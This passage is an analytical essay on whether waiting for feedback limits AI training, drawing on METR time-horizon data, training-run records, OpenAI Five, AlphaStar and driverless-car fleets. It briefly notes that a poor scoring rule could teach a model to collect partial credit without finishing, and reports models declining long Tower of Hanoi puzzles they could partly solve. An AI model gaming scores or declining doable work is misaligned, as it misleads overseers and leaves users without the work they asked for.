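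Their reasoning about batches is the part most useful to the argument about time. If a longer horizon makes the gradient three times noisier, a batch three times as large cancels the extra noise exactly. The developer then needs three times as much data but no more updates, and extra copies of the model can gather the data in parallel. McCandlish and colleagues similarly expect harder tasks to have larger critical batch sizes.

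The experiment leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The digits were independent, so a bad answer never affected a later one, and the network never had to explore to find out what earned a reward. Every reward also arrived immediately, although the researchers made it harder to tell which answer had earned it.

### Paying for attempts and waiting for them

If a model needs 500 successive updates, and each must wait for the results of a 24-hour task, training takes 500 days. With 10,000 copies working in parallel, each update can use 10,000 results, or at most 10,000 bits by Ord's measure. Using 100,000 copies would supply ten times as much information each day, but each task would still take 24 hours, so the extra copies would shorten training only if they reduced the number of updates needed. If each task took a month, the same 500 updates would take more than 40 years.

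Developers have several ways to shorten the wait. The times below all start from the 500-day example and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Training time |
|---|---|
| None | 500 days |
| Results can come from a version of the model ten updates old | 50 days |
| A checker can score the work every hour | 21 days |
| The agent works five times as fast | 100 days |
| The first 450 updates use one-hour tasks | 69 days |

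The 50-day figure depends on asynchronous updates. Copies start their tasks at different times, and the training program updates the model whenever enough of them finish. The model has already been updated since those copies started, so it learns from attempts made by an older version. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* explains that on-policy methods need fresh attempts by the current version, while off-policy methods can learn from any data, regardless of who collected it or when, and can reuse it many times. But Q-learning, the most widely used off-policy method, does not yet scale well. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system asynchronously, so training can work with somewhat outdated attempts, but it is less clear how outdated they can be when each attempt lasts a day or a month.

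Scoring intermediate steps works if somebody can tell a good step from a bad one. A programmer can test each part of a program separately, but an investor who has just bought a company cannot get a reliable score every hour, because the value of the purchase depends on what happens later. A poor scoring rule could also teach the model to collect partial credit without finishing the job.

Faster agents shorten any task that consists mostly of thinking, reading and typing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and write code in one go, where a person would revise it. Their speed doesn't help when most of the time is spent waiting for a customer to reply or a drug to take effect.

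How much time shorter tasks save depends on how well the skills learned on them transfer to longer ones. A model that learns to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them on hour-long tasks may need only a little practice on day-long ones. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) recommends a similar approach for training agents, in which the maximum length of an attempt adapts to the agent's competence instead of staying fixed. In the table, the 50 updates that still use day-long tasks take 50 of the 69 days, so the saving is largest if the model needs very few such updates.

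### The length of task that models can complete

If long tasks were making training much less productive, one would expect growth in the length of task that models can complete to slow down. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure of that length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. To find it, METR:

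1. pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed;
2. has the model attempt the same tasks;
3. fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises;
4. reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein gave Daniel Filan some example tasks. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours. Rein explained that the measure deliberately leaves out how much expertise a task needs and is meant to reflect something closer to the number of actions it takes.

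A long task in this sense is one whose parts depend on each other. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. The measure is therefore relevant to work that has to happen in order, although it measures how difficult a task is for a person, not how long a model spends on it.

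Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) updated the estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but growth sped up as tasks got longer. The doubling time was 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

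| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) is the source of the figures for Opus 4.6, and explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to mark an upper limit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached about 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. In the January update, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates.

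The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The test could not rule out that METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

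Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4, but not the growth since o3, which started from well above 30 minutes.

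### Measurements from real work

METR's standard tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. The model also gets a clear goal from the start, whereas a job often involves working out what to do.

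Companies' records of their own work show lower success but also rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The October agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

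Reliable success is still confined to short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares agents' 80% horizons, the length of tasks, measured by how long people take, at which agents succeed 80% of the time. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is 4 hours, but the horizon is about 9 minutes in Google's internal data and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and a company's own experts may be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Although the period is short, this slower growth is a reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the rate at which AI is mastering whole jobs.

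### Why progress did not slow

Models have rarely had to wait days for a score, which is the simplest answer to Patel. A task that takes a person 12 hours may take an agent two or three, and a program can check the result at once. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, and reasoning models then improved two to three times faster than other models. The three that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. The fourth, which did not speed up, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on that kind of problem, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

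This pattern fits Ord's guess about why reinforcement learning works so well despite being so inefficient. He thinks it makes a model very good at the tasks it is trained on and does little for anything else. DeepMind's early game-playing systems, for instance, learned to beat people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

Some transfer must nevertheless take place if models handle longer tasks than they practised on. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and use of tools. These would help with long tasks whatever tasks a model learned them on. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, adds persistence to the list. When researchers asked models to solve versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that take hundreds of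 moves, the models worked out how many moves they would need and declined to try, though they could do any short stretch of the moves or write a program to do them all. Training models to keep going could therefore let them complete longer tasks without making them any cleverer.

Goedecke also suspects that developers are getting much more out of each FLOP, often by fixing mistakes. For example, OpenAI's first attempt at training GPT-4 reportedly added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise for large totals. Goedecke's suspicion is plausible, but Goedecke doesn't measure how much compute such fixes save. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, show one way to waste less compute. In two computer games, they used small runs to predict the best settings and model size for runs with up to 100 times more compute, and set a new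 record in one of the games. It is unclear whether such predictions hold for tasks that take days.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and to the software around the model, rather than to larger models. Such tools also weaken the argument about waiting, because an agent that can run its code learns within seconds whether a step worked, long before it receives a final score.

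AI may also be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, based on 11 weeks that four METR researchers spent at the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate ranges from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI assistance accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. As Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes, progress was measured by scores on well-specified tests, where a bottleneck caused by slow feedback would be least likely to appear.

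The slowdown may just be late. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the rapid growth to reinforcement learning's low starting point, as Ord does, and predicts that slower doubling will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute. One commenter thought growth in the 80% horizon had already slowed after o3. By November 2026, METR's newer measurements showed little sign of a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

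In the same update, models did badly on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, but only slow confirmation delays training. For example, a bet on next year's sales is easy to score but takes a year to settle. METR's judgement tasks are mostly like the philosophical arguments, which are quick to read but hard to score, so the poor results could reflect unclear scoring and have little to do with delay. To separate the two, a researcher would have to train models on the same task with the same scoring and change only how long the score takes to arrive.

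## Records of how long training runs have taken

Leading language models train for longer each year, but their runs still last only months. One of the longest runs on record, for OpenAI's Dota 2 system, spanned ten months in 2018 and 2019, though the system trained for only 180 days of that time. No developer has reported a run of many years.

### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training time grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), which means it doubles roughly every two years. The estimate comes from 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Runs would reach the economic limit of about nine months in May 2027, but that date is much less certain, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The leading developers may therefore already have reached that limit.

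On this trend, a leading model released in December 2026 would have trained for about seven and a half months. The runs from late 2025 and 2026 described below were all much shorter, but none produced one of the strongest models. Public records don't show whether the trend has held for those models.

If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, compute for the leading models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, but would have grown 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted one year. Over three years, the faster rate multiplies compute by 110 and the slower one by 33. The slower rate is uncertain, with a range of 2.3 to 4.3, because only 19 of the 42 models in the analysis had estimates of both compute and training time.

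These growth rates imply that longer runs account for less than the third of compute growth that Epoch AI credits to them. On a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide growth that multiplies, a 1.4-fold rise is 21% of a 4.8-fold rise, and the drop from 4.8 to 3.2 is 26% of it.

Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, either in larger data centres or by spreading a run over several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, which is about enough for the slower rate. The world's stock of Nvidia computing power was growing 2.3-fold a year in 2025, so training runs can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of all chips. That share has some room to grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic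 and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

### What developers have disclosed

Public records of individual runs are incomplete. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists developers' figures in a table with many blank entries. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model of 2025, it gives 2.1 million chip-hours but no number of chips, so the run could have taken 43 days on 2,048 chips or four days on 20,000. When developers give both figures, dividing chip-hours by chips gives the length of the run. DeepSeek-V3 used 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which is 57 days. Apertus, a Swiss public model, used about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips, or 61 days.

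Four recent reports give more detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first open model from the American company Reflection. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) covers a model from a company of about 30 people, and VentureBeat reports how long the model's pretraining took. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *EngGPT2* (2026) break training down by stage.

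| Model | Date of report | Stage | Chips | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | November 2026 | Pretraining | 6,144 GB300s | 22 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Beam | November 2026 | Reinforcement learning | about 10,500 GB300s | 28 | not known |
| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | All stages | up to 512 A100s | about 41 | 5.7 × 10^22 |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | Pretraining | 2,048 B300s | 33 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
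| Olmo 3 Think 32B | December 2025 | All stages | up to 1,024 H100s | 56 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

The FLOP figures for Beam, Trinity Large and Olmo 3 are calculated using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, and cover pretraining only. All these runs are small by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 150 times as much as Beam's pretraining.

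Beam's reinforcement learning took longer than its pretraining and used more chips. If all the chips ran throughout, it used about 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pretraining. Hugh-Jones's guess that reinforcement learning makes up 1% of training or less is far too low for this model. Reflection generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks, about 40 a second, and updated the model without waiting for all of them to finish. Other developers still spend most of their compute on pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an audit of the Olmo 3 models, reports that pretraining the largest one took 1.05 million of the 1.49 million chip-hours in their final runs.

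Later stages of training can take a much larger share of the time than of the compute. EngGPT2's fine-tuning and other post-training used 4,000 of its 250,000 chip-hours, less than 2%, but took ten of its 41 days. This is weak evidence for the argument about time, because the developers used only 4 to 16 machines for this stage, compared with up to 128 for pretraining, and may have had no reason to hurry. The Olmo team spent nine days on post-training partly because it ran each stage several times with different settings.

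Some training time is spent on work that never reaches the finished model. Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, counts the sudden jumps in error during the pretraining of its largest model. In the first phase, 69% of these jumps happened in stretches of training that the developers later discarded when they went back to an earlier saved copy.

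Before the final training run, companies use compute for experiments, for generating training data and for models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A model that trained for 33 days may have taken a year or more to prepare.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The system trained for 180 of those days, which equals the longest run in the dataset that the Harvard and Epoch AI programme used in 2023. The rest of the time went on restarts and returning to earlier versions.

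The run was this long because OpenAI had no more chips to give it. When the system lost to professionals at a tournament in August 2018, it had been training for about a month and a half. Most of the project's compute was already going to this one model, so the only way to use more was to train for longer (OpenAI, 2019). The version that beat the champions had received eight times as much training compute as the August version, and won 99.9% of its games against it. With eight times the chips, OpenAI might have got there sooner, but not eight times sooner. In small experiments on the early part of training, batches eight times larger made learning only about 2.5 times faster.

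The researchers developed a method they called surgery so that they would not have to restart training each time they changed the system or the game's publisher changed the rules. Surgery turned the old network into one of a new shape that played equally well. In the simplest case, the new network has to choose every move with exactly the same probabilities as the old one. They did this more than twenty times. One rule change came eight days before the championship match, too late to train a new system.

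Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months. That assumes each run takes two months, which is how long they say it took to train Rerun, the later version trained from scratch with the final settings. But they also say Rerun trained from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks. Twenty runs of that length would take about 16 months.

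By either figure, training the finished design took much less time than the original run. Much of the ten months therefore went into working out how to build and train the system. This fits the view that ideas are the limit better than the view that training time is.

OpenAI put the total experience at about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years for each day of training. The ratio of experience to wall-clock time is

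45,000 years × 365 days per year / 180 days = about 91,000

Over the whole ten months, the ratio of game time to real time is about 54,000. It is this high because many games ran at once, not because they ran faster. Each game ran at roughly half normal speed, which let the machines run slightly more than twice as many. A ratio of 91,000 at half speed means that about 180,000 games were going on at any moment, and one network learned from all of them. This pooling made the training possible, since a single player would have needed 45,000 years to play the same matches one after another.

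Pooling worked only when the experience was recent. At first, the researchers collected whole games before using them. Some games took two hours to run, and by the time the data arrived, the network had been updated thousands of times. Learning from such old games was often useless or harmful. In later tests, even data from about eight versions back slowed learning considerably. Each version was 32 updates, so the lag was about 256 updates, or a few minutes of a run that lasted months. The lag in the earlier example, which cut training from 500 days to 50, was only ten updates, though a language model may change more with each update.

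OpenAI solved this by sending in fragments of about half a minute of play. The system could learn from fragments because it earned rewards during the game, such as for collecting resources, and learned to predict how much reward was still to come. A system that practised something with no useful score until the end could not have learned this way.

### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each player runs an economy and an army. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the version of the system that beat two professionals, each by five games to nil, with an extra week of training between the two matches. It came from a league of agents that played each other for 14 days. Each agent used 16 of Google's TPU chips and got up to 200 years of play, so the ratio is

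200 years × 365 days per year / 14 days = about 5,200

A later version had to see the game through a camera view, as people do, and could play all three races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes training it for 44 days, with 12 agents learning at once and 16,000 games in progress for each. It ranked in the top 0.5% of players after 27 days and the top 0.15% after 44. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that it had played for roughly 200 human years, which would make the ratio of playing time to training time about 1,700. That may be too low, because 16,000 games running at normal speed for 44 days would come to about 1,900 years for each agent, so the January figures are a better basis for the ratio.

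AlphaStar needed far less play than OpenAI Five partly because it began by imitating people. Imitation alone, using 971,000 recorded games, produced an agent better than 84% of active players. The figure of 200 years leaves out the experience of the people who played those games. It also covers only one agent in a league whose members learned from playing each other, and the two games differ in difficulty.

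At AlphaStar's ratio, a learner would get twenty years of experience in about 34 hours, and at OpenAI Five's, in less than two hours. Both figures depend on developers being able to run thousands of copies of the game. The experience is also a total over many short matches, so these records can't be used to estimate how long it would take to learn skills whose results take years to appear.

### Building on a trained model

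OpenAI's surgery was an unusual way to avoid starting again. Most developers now simply train an existing model further. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. According to Lu and colleagues, MiniMax made its M1 model by continuing the pretraining of an earlier model and adding three weeks of reinforcement learning.

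Further training can take very little compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages made by training an existing model on another 974 billion tokens. This took about 25,000 chip-hours, or two days on 512 chips. The total excludes tests, failed runs and the compute for the original model, which somebody else had supplied.

Developers can also train copies separately and combine them. The Olmo team split one stage of training into two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, then merged the two models. Reflection trained separate expert models for Beam and merged them by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. In the "on-policy" form that Reflection used, the student produces its own attempts and learns from the teacher's assessment of each token. In both cases, copies learned different things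 at the same time and pooled the results, which is what the commenters under Byrnes's post disagreed about. But the copies could practise these skills independently, so neither case settles what happens when one lesson depends on another.

Reusing earlier training has limits. DeepMind started the later AlphaStar from agents trained only on human games rather than from its earlier champions. The Dota 2 system was weaker after its surgeries than the version trained from scratch.

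Release dates are a poor guide to the length of training because developers reuse models so much. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Four three-month training runs, one after another, would have taken a year. Google must have trained some of these models at the same time, built several on the same base, or finished some well before release, and the release dates don't show which. Arcee AI's releases are easier to trace, because its *Trinity-Large-Preview* page lists several models from one training run, including a copy saved after 10 trillion tokens and a finished base model trained on 17 trillion.

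The same habit can hide long training. If a developer kept training one model for five years and released a new version every few months, each entry in a dataset might show a run of only a few weeks. So the absence of very long runs is weaker evidence against the argument about time than it first appears. The total time spent training a model and the earlier versions it was built from would be a better measure, but public datasets of single runs do not provide it.

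### Why developers stop when they do

A 33-day run could mean that 33 days was enough, or that the developer had a reason to finish quickly. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that the company could have trained Trinity Large on the previous generation of Nvidia chips, but that it would probably have taken two to three months. By then, he said, competitors would have moved on to a new generation of models. Arcee used faster chips to do roughly the same training in less time, as one would expect if computing power and training time are interchangeable, at least at this scale.

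Other developers stopped while their models were still getting better. Beam's scores kept rising as Reflection added reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off after four weeks. OpenAI ended Rerun once it had confirmed that the final settings worked, though its researchers believed the model would have kept improving. OpenAI also tried training OpenAI Five to play 25 of the game's characters, but the system was improving too slowly to reach professional standard before the championship, so it played the match with 17.

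More training would probably have improved all three systems. This doesn't show that time was the limit, because more chips might have brought the same improvement without a longer run. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with the same total compute over, say, one month and six months, and compare the results. The batch-size experiments come close to this for pretraining. Records of finished runs cannot replace such a test, because developers who train for longer usually also differ in their chips, data and methods.

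## Evidence from systems that learn in the physical world and at work

AI systems can learn from text and video games as fast as a developer's chips can process them. A car on the road or a trainee in an office can learn only as events happen, so the case for training time as the limit should be strongest in these settings. Driverless cars are the best test because companies have worked on them for many years and publish their results.

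### How fast a fleet gathers experience

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, with freeways as a target from the start. Waymo first offered the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Those sixteen years are nearly as long as a human upbringing, but collecting driving data takes much less time.

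Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports that Tesla owners drove 6 million miles with the company's supervised self-driving system in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025. At 30 miles an hour, the 2025 total comes to

4.25 × 10^9 miles / 30 miles per hour / 8,760 hours per year = about 16,000 years of driving

Tesla's fleet therefore gained experience about 16,000 times faster than one driver who never stopped. This ratio is about three times AlphaStar's and a sixth of OpenAI Five's, although each car drove at normal speed on real roads. If only one mile in a hundred contained anything worth learning, the fleet would still have collected 160 years of useful driving in a year.

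Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models to predict how a car and the road users around it would move. The training data were 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, which 1,000 cars could collect in 45 days at ten hours a day. The researchers tested models of different sizes in 30-second simulations, counting a test as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute rose.

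Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best use of ten times as much compute is to train a driving model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so more of the compute went to training examples. The researchers suggest this is because of uncommon situations on the road.

More driving data does not guarantee a better self-driving system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that safe driving without supervision might take about 10 billion miles of data, and Tesla's customers have now driven that far. Yet by the end of September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had covered only about 2 million miles without a supervisor, mostly on slower roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles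 in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June. The two companies use different sensors and maps, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but the gap is hard to explain if the amount of driving experience decides who succeeds.

### Rare events, real and simulated

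Data on rare events are the slowest to collect. Suppose a hazard occurs once every 10 million miles. Waymo equates its 271 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles per lifetime, so most people would never encounter this hazard. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would encounter it about once every two weeks. Choosing which data to train on also helps. *ONE-Drive*, a study cited in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that adding rare situations to the training data helped more than adding random ones.

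Simulation can generate hazards that the fleet has never met. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned how the world looks and moves from a huge variety of videos. The simulator can produce matching camera and laser-sensor data for a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also replay a real drive to simulate what would have happened if the car had not given way.

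One of the simulated scenes Waymo showed in February 2026 was a flooded cul-de-sac. In May, Waymo recalled its cars because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, and as a stopgap it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator). Waymo doesn't say whether it had trained the cars on simulated floods, but the recall shows that a company can simulate a hazard before its cars can handle it.

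A simulator is also limited to what its data contain. Some simulated road users in the tests by Baniodeh and colleagues replay recorded movements, and others imitate human drivers. That works for driving because people mostly react in familiar ways on the road, so Reed's objection to simulation is weaker there than in business or politics.

### Safer than people, but not on freeways

Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles on city streets through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% fewer. These are the company's own figures, but the underlying crash data are public. An independent study of about 50 million earlier miles found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers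 in Three Major Cities* (2026)).

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles to judge. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, had told Baron that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". The following year supported him:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in which cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
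| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving starts to resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
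| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides everywhere |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates up to June, and Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) gives those in November. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the November construction-zone events.

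The cars had trouble even though Waymo had data on roadworks. The driving data that Baniodeh and colleagues used in 2025 already included construction zones and freeways. In the recall report, Waymo blamed the software for sometimes failing to recognise the zone and sometimes giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Getting the software to weigh hazards correctly may depend more on better methods than on more years of driving.

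Waymo installed the June update on every car capable of driverless operation within two weeks, whereas 3,871 human drivers would each have had to learn the lesson separately. But copies of one driver also share its blind spots, and seven cars made much the same mistake on the same day. Such copies explore less than an equal number of different people would.

### Where the sixteen years went

Learning from data is only part of what takes time:

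| What takes time | Example | How long | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 447,000 hours of driving | 45 days with 1,000 cars | More cars |
| Engineering | First repair for construction zones | 29 days from the May events to the first updates | Better methods and tools |
| Proving safety | 275 million miles without a death | 55 weeks at 5 million miles a week | More cars |
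| Permission | California's freeway ban | Until the state accepts Waymo's evidence | A decision by officials |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from RAND Corporation research reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, the chance of their driving M miles without a death would be e^(−1.09 × 10^−8 × M). That chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so if a fleet drove that far without a death, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

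Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles to demonstrate safety. Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, mostly by carrying passengers, but says it still can't judge its effect on deaths. It also combines the miles from different versions of its software, because each version alone would have too few. If regulators wanted this kind of proof for every update, testing would take far longer than training.

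Safety reviews also take time. California's motor vehicle department imposed the November ban because the problem had come back after Waymo's earlier repairs (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Even if Waymo's software had learned to avoid the problem perfectly the next day, the company would still have had to wait for the department to review the evidence. Sixteen years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a machine needs to learn to drive, and public records don't allow a better one.

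### Robots and household work

Training data is harder to collect for robots than for cars. Millions of people already drive cars that can carry sensors, but somebody usually has to demonstrate each task to a robot. Baniodeh and colleagues describe this as slow work that depends on people, equipment and logistics. Researchers are trying to avoid this work by training models on ordinary videos without robots, much as Genie 3 was trained.

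In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that the learning algorithm, rather than the hardware, is what limits robots. A person with very little training can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Developers have to visit a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry only because it doesn't learn the way a person does. If he is right, a better algorithm would improve robots more than longer practice would.

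### Why models do not learn on the job

Patel thinks office work has the same problem. He wrote in June 2025 that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). A model might learn his taste after four paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes, which would not produce a saxophonist however good the notes were.

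He therefore expected that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In December, Patel gave another example, a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and she will have another small task the next day. People are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each task they do.

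What Patel finds missing is continual learning, with lessons that last from one task to the next. It is difficult partly because of forgetting. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different skills, so an update that makes it better at one company's invoices can make it worse at something else. Developers have several partial solutions:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
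| Notes and long context | The parameters stay fixed, and the model rereads notes or earlier work | Summaries lose details |
| Small add-ons | The developer trains a few extra parameters for one user and leaves the rest alone | Better for preferences than for large new skills |
| Rehearsal | Training mixes old examples with new ones | Needs the old data and more compute |
| Regular retraining | The developer trains the model on recent work every week or day | Lessons arrive late, and the model may forget |

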